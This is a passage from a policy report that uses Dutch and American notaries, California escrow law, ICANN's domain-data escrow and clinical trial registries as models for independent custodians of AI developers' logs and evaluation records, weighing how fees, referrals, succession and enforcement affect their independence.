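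These results are less contradictory than they look. If competition makes every notary in an area hurry, comparing cheap and expensive offices within that area won't show the effect, but comparing towns with and without competing notaries might. Neither comparison measures bias very well, because a deed that favours a developer over a first-time buyer can be free of mistakes, and the land registry will accept it.

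### Large clients

Evidence on integrity comes mainly from notaries' opinions of one another. Researchers led by Laclé surveyed 310 notaries and 193 candidate notaries for a 2005 study, which the Hammerstein committee used. About two-thirds said the profession put a deed's profitability before its quality. Of the notaries, 59% thought the profession cared more about keeping large clients than about protecting the weaker party.

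Most respondents said they still followed the rules themselves. They may have been right, and gossip about a few colleagues could have influenced their view of the whole profession. But they may also have had the kind of unconscious bias that Moore and colleagues described in auditors.

Some evidence about notaries' conduct supported the worry. A government survey found that 8% of notaries charged fees that depended on the result and 6% broke the ban on commissions. Disciplinary rulings more than doubled between 1999 and 2003, to over 300 a year, although complaints to the KNB stayed at around 250. The increase in rulings could mean that notaries were behaving worse, or only that they were more willing to complain about rivals.

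The committee found no sign of a large-scale decline in quality or integrity, but it worried about notaries who spent less time on advice and about powerful clients in the housing market. Some developers could dictate a very low fee, which the notary had little choice but to accept. This fits the calculation about protected income, since a developer with hundreds of houses to sell is worth far more to a notary than any single buyer.

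Even so, the committee unanimously rejected a return to fixed fees, except as an emergency measure. It argued that fixed fees do not guarantee good work, are expensive to set properly and reduce the incentive to become more efficient. Duflo and colleagues made a similar point about higher fees in Gujarat.

Instead, the committee wanted notaries to get involved before the parties signed a contract, as already happened in Amsterdam, where an estate agent would take the buyer and seller to a notary to go through the contract together. A notary who first sees a sale after both sides are bound can record it accurately but can do little to make it fair. AI verifiers who first see a model a few days before its release are in a similar position.

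The committee also recommended compulsory audits of the content of deeds, because the KNB's existing audits covered only how an office was run. It disagreed strongly with the CPB about entry. The CPB's economists suggested dropping the business-plan test and the rule that kept offices from specialising, but the committee thought both protected quality.

### When the income disappeared

Notaries still made good profits in the first years after their fees were deregulated. *Kwaliteit in zware tijd*, a study by Ter Voert and Zwenk of the justice ministry's research centre, puts the average profit per notary at €210,000 to €240,000 a year from 2004 to 2007. Then the property market collapsed, and by 2009 the average had fallen to €55,000. The share of offices making no profit rose from 2% in 2007 to 30% in 2009.

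The quality of notaries' work did not fall sharply, which suggests that a high income was not the main thing keeping them careful. The land registry found faults in 2.8% of property deeds in 2009, compared with 2.7% in each of the two previous years. (These figures count more kinds of fault than the earlier studies did, so the levels are not comparable.) According to Advocatie, the number of notaries reprimanded or punished by disciplinary bodies fell from 70 in 2007 to 62 in 2008, then rose to 73 in 2009 before the year was over.

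Many offices had cut spending on staff, training and software, and the damage could take years to appear. Ter Voert and Zwenk could not assess the legal content of deeds, or establish whether competition or the slump had affected it. Notaries also kept their monopoly, so they could expect better years if they stayed in office. Still, the slump is evidence against the idea that notaries work carefully only while they are rich.

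Dolf Plaggemars, a former chairman of the KNB, continued the argument over minimum fees with a doctoral thesis supporting them for ordinary house sales. According to Advocatie, he reasoned that clients can compare prices but not quality, so the cheapest notary wins. But he also wanted to make entry easier, according to the KNB's *Onderzoek Plaggemars naar marktwerking*. A government can keep either protection, fixed fees or limited entry, without the other.

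The latest official evaluation, *Staat van het Notariaat deel II* (Krol, Bartlema and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the quality of notaries' work is generally well secured. Complaints have fallen since 2022, and disciplinary bodies rarely uphold them. Notaries must now undergo peer review as well as government supervision. Peers will spot more than outsiders would, but may also be more forgiving.

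Krol and colleagues also note that notaries must refuse to help with money laundering, but their duty of confidentiality prevents them from warning one another about a suspicious client. A client whom one notary refuses can therefore try another. Clients of AI verifiers could do the same, but a register of AI evaluations would expose this if it also listed the assignments that verifiers refused.

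Personal liability can also discourage people from owning a practice. Candidates and employed notaries named greater liability and disciplinary risk among the drawbacks of ownership. The number of notaries who own their practice fell from 1,259 in 2020 to 1,200 in 2025, though retirements and the price of buying into a practice also contributed. Making AI evaluators personally liable for a disaster could likewise drive many of them away.

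### American notaries and the foreclosure papers

A notary public in the United States has a much smaller job. Nahuis and Noailly describe it as clerical work, in which the notary certifies who signed a document but does not deal with its legal content. Most states require no legal training, and many people become notaries because their employer needs one. States cap the fees at a few dollars. California, for example, allows $15 per signature.

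These caps protect customers from overcharging but do little for independence, because hardly any notaries live on the fees. An employee who notarises the boss's documents depends on a salary, and could be fired for refusing to stamp one but would lose little income if the notary's commission were taken away. California law bars notaries from acting where they have a direct financial interest, but does not count working for an interested party as such an interest.

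The weakness became a national scandal in 2010. To seize a home through the courts, a lender usually had to file a sworn statement from somebody who knew the facts of the debt, and a notary had to certify that this person had appeared and sworn to it. Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed as many as 10,000 documents a month. He had not checked the facts, and no notary was present when he signed. GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states that September, and other large lenders soon found similar problems.

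At DocX, a company that prepared mortgage papers for lenders, employees forged signatures and notarised the forgeries. The Justice Department said there were more than a million fraudulent documents. Lorraine Brown, who had run the company, pleaded guilty in 2012 and was sentenced to five years in prison.

Many of the homeowners were behind on their payments, so the false papers did not always lead to a wrongful foreclosure. But courts were supposed to be able to treat the notary's stamp as evidence that a named person had sworn to the facts, and on these documents it was no evidence of that. In 2012 the five largest mortgage companies reached a settlement worth about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states over foreclosure abuses. Among other things, it barred them from paying staff by volume in ways that encouraged haste.

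An AI developer that had its own employees certify its logs would have the same problem, even if a government licensed them.

Online notarisation could make some of this misconduct easier to catch. Florida requires notaries who work by video to keep a recording of each session for ten years, so an investigator can check whether the signer appeared. The recording won't show whether the notary felt free to refuse. Dutch notaries are mostly willing to handle standard deeds online, such as the removal of a paid-off mortgage. But Krol and colleagues found that for family matters, notaries want to meet clients in person to judge whether everyone understands what they are agreeing to.

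### When the record keeper leaves

A deed can matter for decades after its notary has retired or died. KNB's *Notaries Act*, an English guide to the Dutch law, lists notarial archives as a separate part of the act. When a notary leaves office, another notary takes over the deeds and registers, and the deeds eventually go to a public archive. The collection belongs to the office, so a departing notary cannot destroy it or sell it to a client.

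Succession became a practical concern when notaries' incomes fell. By 2010 almost 5% of Dutch notaries were under special financial supervision, up from 1% or 2% before the slump. Nahuis and Noailly had already recommended rules to keep services going if a notary went bankrupt, and suggested keeping clients' money out of reach of the notary's creditors.

California protects notaries' records in a similar way, even though it lets employees notarise for their employers. Notaries there keep a journal of every official act. The journal belongs to the notary, even if the employer paid for it, and the employer cannot take it when the notary leaves the job. A notary who gives up the commission must hand the journal to the county clerk.

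An AI evidence custodian that relies on a few donors or clients could fail much faster than a notary's office. Its charter should name a successor, set aside money for the transfer and bar the watched party from buying the archive. The successor would also need the decryption keys and the software to read the logs, because a court can't use files that nobody can open.

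## Escrow agents: holding money, software and data for two sides

An escrow agent holds something only until the two sides have met conditions they agreed beforehand, whereas a notary keeps a deed permanently. In a California house sale, for example, the buyer pays the price to an escrow company and the seller gives it the signed deed. The company hands each side what it is owed once both have done everything in their joint instructions, so neither has to go first and trust the other to follow.

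An escrow agent normally earns the same fee whichever side gains from a release. An agent who favoured the seller would risk losing the buyer's business, whereas an auditor or credit rating agency has only one client to please. Escrow could suit AI records for the same reason, since a developer and a regulator could both be parties to the agreement. But the agent has a reason to favour one side if that side, or someone advising it, brings in far more business than the other.

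### California's Escrow Law

California licenses independent escrow companies through its Department of Financial Protection and Innovation (DFPI). DFPI's *Application for Escrow Agents, Joint Control Agents, and/or Internet Escrow Agents License* (2020) requires the applicant to be a corporation whose primary purpose is escrow. The applicant must also show, with audited accounts, a tangible net worth of at least $50,000, including $25,000 in liquid assets beyond its current liabilities. According to EDD's *California Occupational License*, a state careers guide, the main office must also have a manager with five years' experience, and the company must pay a yearly fee of $2,800 per location.

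A company's $50,000 would not replace the money from a single house sale, so customers depend much more on how the company holds their funds. It must put them in trust accounts, separate from its own money, where its creditors can't claim them. The company pays an outside accountant to audit it every year, which brings back the "auditee pays" conflict, but the regulator can also inspect the books.

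Epik, a domain-name company in Washington state, shows why governments license escrow agents. It ran an escrow service without a licence, and by April 2023 it had admitted having trouble paying customers, some of whom said it owed them hundreds of thousands of dollars. Murphy (2023), in the domain-industry news page *DENIC kicks out NCC as ICANN's sole escrow agent*, also reports allegations of financial mismanagement.

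Employees can still steal money held in separate accounts, so California requires escrow companies to join the Escrow Agents' Fidelity Corporation, a mutual body that covers specified losses, such as theft of customers' money by a member's staff. Since members pay for one another's losses, they have a reason to keep dishonest people out of the trade. The corporation issues certificates to people who work in escrow and can refuse, suspend or revoke them, according to Public.Law's *CA Fin Code Section 17331*. But an industry body could also use this power against troublesome newcomers. A person refused a certificate may take the dispute to a neutral arbitrator if both sides agree.

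A similar fund for AI custodians could compensate people harmed by a theft, but it couldn't replace the evidence as it could stolen money, because a missing log may have no substitute. A custodian would need duplicate copies as well as insurance.

The Escrow Law exempts banks, insurers and firms that search property titles, most of which answer to other regulators. It also exempts lawyers who act for a client in the deal and don't run an escrow business, and real estate brokers for sales in which they are already involved. A broker whose commission depends on a sale may therefore hold the money for it. An AI law that licensed independent custodians but exempted developers' law firms or cloud providers would have the same weakness.

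### Paying for referrals

Most people buy a house only a few times in their lives and let their broker or lender suggest an escrow company. Suppose a broker sends one company 50 sales a year, each worth $2,000 in fees. The company would lose $100,000 a year by annoying the broker but perhaps only one fee by annoying a buyer. V in the condition for honest reporting then depends on the broker, who isn't one of the two sides the agent is supposed to serve.

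California bars escrow agents from paying anyone except their own employees for referring customers (Public.Law's *Financial Code section 17420*). A parallel rule in the Civil Code covers everyone who acts as an escrow agent, including those exempt from licensing (Justia's *2011 California Code*, 2011).

People have found ways to disguise the payments. When Ronald Reagan was governor, the California Commissioner of Corporations heard of a broker who asked or required escrow agents to buy advertising in listing books and other publications (*Section 17420, Financial Code*). At a 2021 hearing, a speaker said escrow companies were worried about rivals who charged sellers a flat fee or nothing, and suspected that buyers were covering the difference through hidden charges (DFPI, 2021). The speaker thought some of this worry came from confusion about the legal limits, so the complaints don't prove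 that the rivals broke the law.

Under the same section of the Financial Code, an agent must wait until the escrow closes to draw or receive any fee that depends on the outcome, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Financial Code*. But an agent who gets paid only at closing still has a reason to play down a problem that might end the sale. The agent may favor neither buyer nor seller and still want the deal to go through. An AI custodian whose fee came due when a model was released would have the same bias.

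The national evidence comes mainly from title insurance, which protects a buyer or lender if someone else turns out to have a claim on the property. Title agents sell the insurance and often handle the closing too. *Title Insurance* (2007), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, examined competition and oversight in this market. Earlier GAO work, quoted by PropertyCasualty360 (2006), had found that consumers rarely know enough to compare title insurers, so agents market to the brokers and lenders who advise them. Brokers, lenders and builders were also increasingly buying shares in title agencies. This arrangement, called an affiliated business, lets them profit from referrals without receiving a referral fee.

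In 2006, GAO told Congress that investigators had alleged several kinds of kickback. Some title insurers allegedly passed part of the premium to a reinsurer that the referring company owned, and others allegedly offered discounted business services. Some "shell" title agencies appeared to do no real work except pass payments to the people who sent customers. GAO did not measure how common these practices were.

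Regulators in the states GAO visited had made only limited efforts to oversee title agents and, until recently, had seldom acted on alleged kickbacks, according to Inman (2007), a property news outlet. GAO recommended that the federal housing department get the power to fine title companies and clarify its rules on referral fees and affiliated businesses. According to GAO (2007), the department continued to consider action on affiliated businesses, and state officials in Florida and California said a joint working group had helped them bring several cases.

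Larger penalties came in January 2015, when the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had taken over enforcement, and Maryland's attorney general acted against Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase. The bureau said the banks' loan officers had sent borrowers to Genuine Title in return for cash, marketing materials and information about potential customers. Wells Fargo agreed to a civil penalty of $24 million and JPMorgan Chase to one of $600,000. DFPI's *EAC Meeting Minutes* (2026) describe SB 825, a California measure confirming that the state's regulator can act against unfair, deceptive or abusive practices by escrow agents.

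A column in Inman (2007) argued that more enforcement and consumer education would not work while federal law permitted affiliated businesses. The columnist was right that fines leave the conflict of interest in place, though a possible $24 million penalty should discourage the cruder forms of payment. A ban on referral payments for AI custodians would have to cover advertising, discounts and shared ownership as well as cash. Referrals might come from insurers, cloud providers or the developers' own advisers.

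### Domain-name records

The closest working model for an AI record-keeper is the escrow of internet domain name records. When someone buys a domain name, a registrar records who owns it. A registry runs the master list of names under an ending such as .com. ICANN, the non-profit that oversees the system, requires both to deposit copies of their data with an escrow agent.

ICANN had planned for years to require registrars to deposit copies of their customer records in escrow, but it only began doing so in 2007, when the collapse of a registrar called RegisterFly forced it to act. RegisterFly at first refused to give ICANN its customer records, and a significant portion of those it later supplied were deficient, according to ICANN (2007). Levine (2007) pointed out at the time that ICANN should already have had copies in escrow but had never set up the scheme.

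ICANN's *Registrar Data Escrow Specifications 2024* (2024) requires a registrar to send its full records once a week. A registrar that handles 100,000 or more registration-years a quarter (one registration-year is one name registered for one year) must also send newly added names every day. If a registrar offers a privacy service, which publishes its own contact information instead of the customer's, the records must include the customer's details. A 2025 version has replaced these specifications, with changes that reflect new rules on registration data and encryption.

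The registrar computes a hash of each file, then compresses the file, encrypts it so that only the agent can open it, and adds a digital signature to show who sent it. The agent checks the signature and hash, looks for empty required fields and duplicate names, and tests whether email addresses and phone numbers have a valid format. If any record is faulty, the whole deposit fails.

The agent has 24 hours to tell ICANN whether a deposit was valid, faulty or missing, and it works with the registrar to correct problems. An AI custodian should likewise alert a regulator when a developer's logs stop arriving. If it told only the developer, the people relying on the logs might not learn about the gap until they needed the missing data.

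ICANN's *Registrar Data Escrow Agreement* (2017), a contract for registrars that used the British firm NCC Group, sets out four grounds for release:

- ICANN and the registrar ask for it together.
- ICANN confirms that the registrar's accreditation has ended.
- ICANN states that its accreditation contract otherwise permits release.
- ICANN reports that a court or other authority has ordered it.

The registrar cannot veto the last three. The agent also doesn't have to judge whether the registrar has failed, which leaves less room for pressure or bias. The 2017 contract gave the agent five business days to hand over the data, and the 2024 rules cut this to 24 hours after a signed email from ICANN. ICANN can use the data only to keep customers' registrations running while another registrar takes over.

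This design relies heavily on ICANN's good faith, since ICANN usually decides when to demand the data. In AI, a regulator with the same power could demand a developer's secrets on a pretext. A custodian could ask for confirmation from a court or a second official before releasing anything sensitive, but this would delay the release in an emergency.

Two other terms would need changing for AI. The 2017 agent had to tell the registrar about subpoenas unless the law prohibited it, and to report any release within 24 hours. A developer under investigation could use such a warning to destroy evidence that the custodian didn't hold. The rules also require approved agents to erase deposits after a year unless the registrar agrees to a longer period. That protects customers' privacy, and an old list of domain owners has little use. AI evidence may need to be kept longer, since the missing data in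 the Tesla case surfaced more than five years after the crash.

### Who pays the data agents

| Who deposits | Who pays the agent | Who chooses the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Registrar using ICANN's designated agent | ICANN | ICANN |
| Registrar using another approved agent | Registrar | Registrar, from ICANN's list |
| Registry | Registry | Registry, from a separate approved list |

The vast majority of registrars take the free option, Murphy reports. Registrars and registries still bear the cost as a group, because they provide most of ICANN's income. But the designated agent can't lose a registrar's fee by reporting a bad deposit, because ICANN pays the agent. This arrangement is close to a pooled fund. ICANN paid NCC about $800,000 a year, only roughly a tenth of what AVERI had raised by January 2026. AI records would cost more to store, since an AI agent's log can be enormous compared with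 the few lines of a domain registration.

A registrar that pays for its own agent could in theory look for a lenient one. ICANN limits this by approving the agents, keeping the right to inspect them and forbidding them to share ownership, management or staff with the registrar. The 2017 contract limited price rises to one a year, of no more than 5% or the rate of inflation, whichever was greater. If a registrar changed agents, the old agent had to keep the past year's deposits until ICANN confirmed that the new one had them. Similarly, an AI developer that leaves its custodian after a dispute shouldn't be able to take the archive with it.

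Free escrow gives ICANN's chosen supplier a large advantage. In 2015 about 20 European registrars complained that a court ruling on privacy had made it illegal for them to keep using Iron Mountain, the American agent that ICANN funded. They could switch to a European agent only at their own expense, so they asked ICANN to subsidise one. ICANN later funded two agents, then returned to one in 2023 when it chose DENIC, which runs Germany's .de domain. One registrar wrote on internetnews.me that service had improved noticeably when it moved to DENIC, but this is a single customer's opinion. ICANN's *Registrar Data Escrow Program* now lists DENIC as the free agent, and the only alternatives are three Chinese organisations and one Russian one that registrars must pay for themselves, so most registrars have little practical choice.

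### When a registrar fails

The small registrar Pheenix stopped answering ICANN in 2020. ICANN's *Notice of Termination of Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2021) ended its accreditation the following year, and ICANN looked for a company to take over about 6,500 registrations (ICANN (2021)). The registrar EnCirca took them over.

*Domainers at risk as EnCirca takes over deadbeat registrar's customer base* (Murphy, 2021) reports that EnCirca found the escrowed records often contained nothing to identify the owner. Many customers had used proxy services, which register a name on somebody else's behalf, and some of the addresses on file no longer worked. The automated checks could confirm that an email address had the right format, but not that it would reach the owner. EnCirca therefore had to ask people to prove ownership with receipts or bank statements, and it expected many names to remain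 unclaimed. It had met the same problem in 2018, when it took over the domain names of 49 of Pheenix's shell registrars.

Escrowed data is sometimes only a backup. When ICANN closed the registrar AlpNames in 2019, it had to move about 680,000 registrations (Namazi (2019), in *ICANN Seeks Gaining Registrar for Bulk Transfer*). Domain Incite expected most customers to suffer little, partly because the outside firm that ran AlpNames's systems presumably still had current data.

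A court can also delay a rescue, whatever the contract says about release. Net 4 India was already insolvent when its customers began to have serious trouble renewing and moving their domain names in September 2020. ICANN received more than 8,000 complaints and requests for help. In February 2021 it gave notice that it would end the company's accreditation, but the official handling the insolvency asked an Indian tribunal to block the termination. The dispute was still delaying the transfer of the names in late April, according to ICANN (2021). In the meantime, ICANN asked the registries not to delete names that customers had been unable to renew. An AI custodian's release terms would need to hold up in a bankruptcy court, because a failing developer's creditors, as well as its victims, may want its logs.

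Some registrars stop making deposits. ICANN's *2025 Enforcement Reasons for Registrars and Registries* (2025) lists ten breach notices to registrars that year, four of them partly over escrow. One went to 0101 Internet in Hong Kong, which had not completed its move from NCC to a new agent. NCC was due to stop serving registrars in November 2024, but ICANN did not send the notice until September 2025. In it, ICANN warned that customers would have "no chance of recovery" if the company failed (ICANN (2025)). ICANN ended the company's accreditation in January 2026, leaving about 1,200 domain names to be moved without proper deposits (Murphy (2026), in *"Lowest Price Guaranteed!" $48 .com registrar canned*).

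Only four notices in a year may mean that most registrars comply. The count is weak evidence of the quality of their deposits, since Pheenix's gaps became clear only when somebody tried to use the data. Registrars that miss deposits also tend to have other problems, so the companies most likely to need a rescue may have the worst backups. CircleID's *ICANN Terminates Two Registrars as DNS Abuse and Compliance Failures Escalate* reports that ICANN terminated IPIP Inc. in August 2026 for failing to make deposits, pay its fees and meet other obligations.

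### Source code

Businesses use a similar arrangement for software they depend on but can't repair themselves. The supplier deposits its source code (the instructions that programmers write and edit) with an escrow agent, who releases it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. The contract specifies who pays the agent. Customers often do, since they get the protection, but a supplier may pay to reassure several customers at once.

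If the supplier pays the agent, it may stop when it runs into difficulty. One sample contract on Law Insider, a library of legal clauses, lets the agent collect any unpaid fees before releasing the code, so a customer might have to settle its failed supplier's bill. Some domain registries have instead had contracts that let ICANN demand the data if the registry hasn't paid its agent (Law Insider). This suits a custodian of evidence much better, because the watched party can't block access by withholding payment.

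Source code can be useless without the necessary tools, passwords, outside components and build instructions. An agent can check a deposit by listing its files or, for a higher fee, by trying to build a working program from them. Escrow companies have said that most of the deposits they test are incomplete. But they sell the tests, and customers who pay for one may already suspect a problem, so nobody can infer from this how many deposits would fail in general.

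ICANN can have every deposit checked by computer because all registrars use a common format. AI developers' logs are more like source code, since each company arranges them differently and reading them may require that company's software. A custodian could test whether the logs are usable by asking an outside evaluator to reconstruct an incident from the stored records alone.

Even that test would miss an incident the developer never deposited. Domain registries can partly check registrars' deposits, because they have their own list of every name each registrar manages. Comparing the two lists would reveal a missing name, though not always a missing owner. No outsider has a comparable list of everything an AI system has done. Numbering log entries as the system creates them would expose later deletions, but a developer could still switch logging off or run a system that isn't logged. To find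 those gaps, a custodian would need to compare the logs with another source, such as a cloud provider's record of the computing power the developer used.

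## Clinical trial registries: public funding and incomplete records

A clinical trial registry records a trial before anyone knows the result, so outsiders can later notice if something is missing. Notaries and escrow agents can rarely offer this check, because they see only what the parties bring them. The registry entry gives the trial a number and a date, and states who will take part, what treatment they will get and what the researchers will measure. The trial's sponsor is the company, university or government agency responsible for it.

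A sponsor can mislead doctors by publishing its successful trials and leaving out the failures. If every trial is listed in a public registry, anyone can look for trials without results. Researchers can also change the outcome they report after seeing the data. They might set out to show that a heart drug prevents deaths, find that it doesn't, and then present a fall in blood pressure as their main result. A registry entry made before the trial would show that they had planned to count deaths.

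Choosing the outcome afterwards works because chance produces some false successes. Under the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of appearing to help on any one measure. If researchers take 20 unrelated measures, the chance that at least one looks good is

1 − 0.975²⁰ ≈ 40%

Real measures often move together, which usually lowers the figure. Shopping for credit ratings creates a similar bias.

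### Who pays for the registries

Congress ordered the creation of the largest registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 1997. The National Library of Medicine runs it and charges sponsors nothing. The library is part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, so taxpayers pay for it. By July 2024 the registry held more than 500,000 studies, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*.

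The British registry ISRCTN, which opened in 2000, instead charges a fee for each study. According to its *FAQs*, ISRCTN has no overall government grant and the fee is £250 plus tax. The fee was £100 in 2005 (Global Health Trials' *Trial registration*). Researchers or their institutions usually pay, but Britain's health department covers eligible studies that the national research funder has adopted, so ISRCTN receives some public money through individual study fees.

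A flat fee paid at the start doesn't depend on how the trial turns out. A sponsor that threatened to leave over an awkward entry could withhold only £250, so V in the condition for honest reporting is tiny. ISRCTN does lose a fee when it rejects a study, which gives it some reason to accept careless entries. Its editors check each entry before publishing it, but they don't verify everything the researchers tell them.

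ISRCTN also doesn't let sponsors delete an entry once it is public, and it adds updates with a date stamp instead of overwriting the original. If the registry closed, its records would go to another registry in the World Health Organization's network. An AI custodian could copy all these terms, but probably not the price. If a few frontier developers registered a total of 100 evaluations a year, fees of £250 each would raise £25,000, which wouldn't pay for one skilled employee.

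Smaller registries have had serious funding problems. TranspariMED's *As clinical trial registries struggle to adopt new functions* reports that the Thai registry once went dormant for months when its funds ran out, and that India's came close to shutting down. TranspariMED, which campaigns for fuller reporting of trials, also describes the Pan-African and Lebanese registries as having limited or insecure funding.

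The World Health Organization (WHO) sets standards for the "primary registries" in its network. WHO's *ISRCTN registry*, a profile of the British registry, lists several of the criteria. A primary registry should accept trials before they begin, be open to all sponsors internationally or within particular countries, publicly display a standard set of 24 data items, and try to keep its entries up to date. WHO will also require registries to collect results in structured tables, which a former registry manager described to TranspariMED as the hardest job a registry can take on. WHO doesn't seem to have offered the poorer registries any money or technical help to do this.

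### The journals' rule

None of these registries has much reason to favor a sponsor, but their independence doesn't make sponsors register. Some of the pressure to register came from medical journals. In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors required researchers to register a trial before enrolling the first participant, as a condition of publication. The journals are relying parties, since they and their readers need to know whether a paper reports what the researchers set out to test. They don't have to pay the registries to have this influence, because researchers want to publish.

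More than ten years later, a quarter of trials without an industry sponsor still did not meet the requirement, according to the systematic review *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials*. Industry-sponsored trials did better, with 2.8% unregistered and another 5% registered late. The rule from relying parties left a substantial gap, although these figures don't separate the journals' effect from that of funders and governments, which also began to demand registration.

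The review could measure that gap because it started from trials that research ethics committees had approved, including those nobody had entered in a registry. Britain now uses the approval process to close part of the gap. Since January 2022 its research authorities have automatically registered drug trials on ISRCTN when sponsors apply through a combined review system (Clinical Trials Toolkit). Sponsors can ask to defer publication of some early trials. An AI law could similarly require a registry entry to be created automatically when a developer applies to release a model, with sensitive details sealed for a fixed period.

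Journals have less influence over a company that wants to hide a failed trial, because it has no paper to submit. Journals also don't reliably catch differences between the registry and the papers they do publish. In *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020) examined large late-stage trials published in leading journals in 2016 and the first half of 2017, and found at least one discrepancy between the registry's results and the paper's in 74% of them. Some discrepancies may have been trivial, but a reader would have had to compare the two to know.

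### The law on results

A 2007 US law goes further than the journals' rule by requiring sponsors of certain trials to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov, whether or not they publish a paper. The deadline is normally one year after researchers collect the last data on the main outcome. The law covers most trials of drugs, biological products and medical devices regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but it exempts phase 1 trials, which are early tests mostly of safety. Most studies on ClinicalTrials.gov fall outside the law.

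The government took until 2016 to publish the detailed rule on which trials the law covered, and the rule took effect in January 2017. In *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) measured whether sponsors were obeying it. They downloaded all 316,342 trials in the registry on 16 September 2019 and applied the rule's criteria to each one. After they removed trials that the law didn't cover, whose results weren't yet due, or that had permission to delay reporting, 4,209 were left.

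Sponsors had posted results on time for 1,722 of these trials, or 40.9%. Including late postings, the share was 63.8%, and the other 1,523 trials had no posted results. The median trial reported 59 days late. The share reporting on time had stopped rising in July 2018.

Industry sponsors met the deadline for 50% of their trials, compared with 34% for universities and other non-industry sponsors (Fierce Biotech's *More than half clinical trials still hidden from public view*). US government agencies did worst, at 31.4%, though they had only 194 trials due. Public funding had made ClinicalTrials.gov independent of drug companies, but it had not made government agencies submit their own records reliably.

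Experience seems to matter as much as motive. After adjusting for other differences, DeVito and colleagues found that the odds of reporting on time were about 12 times as high for sponsors with the most registered trials as for the smallest sponsors. Large sponsors can afford staff who work almost entirely on this kind of paperwork. Among overdue trials, however, industry trials were more likely than others to remain unreported. This could reflect deliberate concealment of bad results, but the study can't show why any particular sponsor failed to report.

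Goldacre had long campaigned for trial reporting and had a stake in the findings. But the study's code and data are public, and when the registry's data left it unclear whether a trial's results were due, the researchers left that trial out. The study counted only results on the registry, so some of the "missing" trials may have appeared in journals. A journal article doesn't satisfy the law, but doctors could have seen the result there.

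The registry's openness made this audit possible. An AI custodian that kept every record secret could still publish a list of registered evaluations, showing when each report was due and which had arrived. Outsiders could then measure how complete its records were without seeing a developer's secrets.

### Reporting rates in 2026

More trials now have results, although estimates differ.

| Trials that US law covers | Results on the registry | Results missing |
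|---|---|---|
| September 2019, DeVito and colleagues | 63.8% | 36.2% |
| 2026, FDA's estimate | 70.4% | 29.6% |
| 2026, an independent tracker | 78.5% | 21.5% |

The 2026 figures come from FDA (2026) and from TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* (2026). They may overstate how far behaviour has improved, because sponsors of older trials have had more years to submit late results. The counts also use different methods. *Retrieval-enhanced drafting of ClinicalTrials.gov data elements from clinical protocols* cites figures showing that up to 16–18% of trials NIH funded between 2019 and 2022 were registered late, and only about half had results posted on time. NIH's policy covers more trials than the law does, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the table.

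The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day, so a trial that is a year overdue could cost its sponsor over $3.6 million. The FDA first sends a preliminary notice asking for voluntary correction. If the sponsor doesn't respond adequately, the FDA can issue a formal notice of noncompliance and then a fine. TranspariMED reports that by May 2026 the FDA had sent only eight warning letters and had never imposed a fine. The FDA sent two more noncompliance letters in October 2026, to the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex (Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

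For registered trials, ClinicalTrials.gov has raised q, the chance of discovery, to nearly one, because anyone can see when a result is overdue. But L, the loss from being caught, has remained low because the fines are not enforced.

The FDA has some excuse for its caution. TranspariMED calls the law badly written because officials may have to search each trial's files to determine whether the law applies. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM), a campaign group, petitioned the FDA to impose fines anyway. The FDA refused, citing its discretion, but agreed to publish its preliminary notices, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

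UAEM says the formal notices have been highly successful in getting sponsors to comply. That is encouraging, but the evidence comes from very few cases, which the FDA chose itself. The reported success also makes the small number of notices harder to defend, since a letter costs far less than a legal battle over a fine.

On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about over 3,000 trials that appeared to lack required results. The FDA told the magazine Undark that automated emails let it do more with its existing resources than case-by-case reviews would. TranspariMED had proposed this approach and expects it to bring in hundreds of results. Christopher Morten, a law professor behind the UAEM petition, feared that the effort might be "more symbolic than substantive". Reminders should work on a university that forgot a deadline, but probably not on a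 company that is deliberately hiding a bad result.

*Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a site run by the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science, does part of the FDA's job. It ranks sponsors by name and calculates the fines the government could have imposed. The institute built it because the FDA doesn't publicly track compliance. The institute asks visitors to help fund the site, so this public check on a taxpayer-funded registry depends partly on donations.

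### Did registration change the results?

The best-known sign that registration makes research more honest is in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015). It covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all supported by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two (8%) of the 25 published from 2000 onwards.

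All 25 later trials were registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and none of the earlier ones were. Researchers could therefore no longer quietly replace the main outcome with a measure that showed better results. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, nearly half of the later trials might have looked like successes, close to the earlier rate.

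Kaplan and Irvin also tested other explanations for why the later trials failed more often. The share of trials using placebos hardly changed (60% before 2000 and 64% after), so a shift to comparing new drugs with effective treatments probably does not explain the failures. Drug companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, but such support would be expected to favour positive results.

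The comparison still can't prove that registration caused the drop. Every later trial had registered and no earlier one had, so the effect of registration can't be separated from the effects of anything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care was improving, which left new treatments less to add. The institute had also become more closely involved in running trials, and journals were demanding fuller accounts of methods. Kaplan and Irvin say their design doesn't allow conclusions about cause.

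The timing of the entries is another weakness. Twelve of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 1997, when Congress ordered the registry created. Many of these were probably under way before anyone could register them. A late entry could still stop researchers from changing the outcome at the end, but some of them may already have been planning more carefully before they registered.

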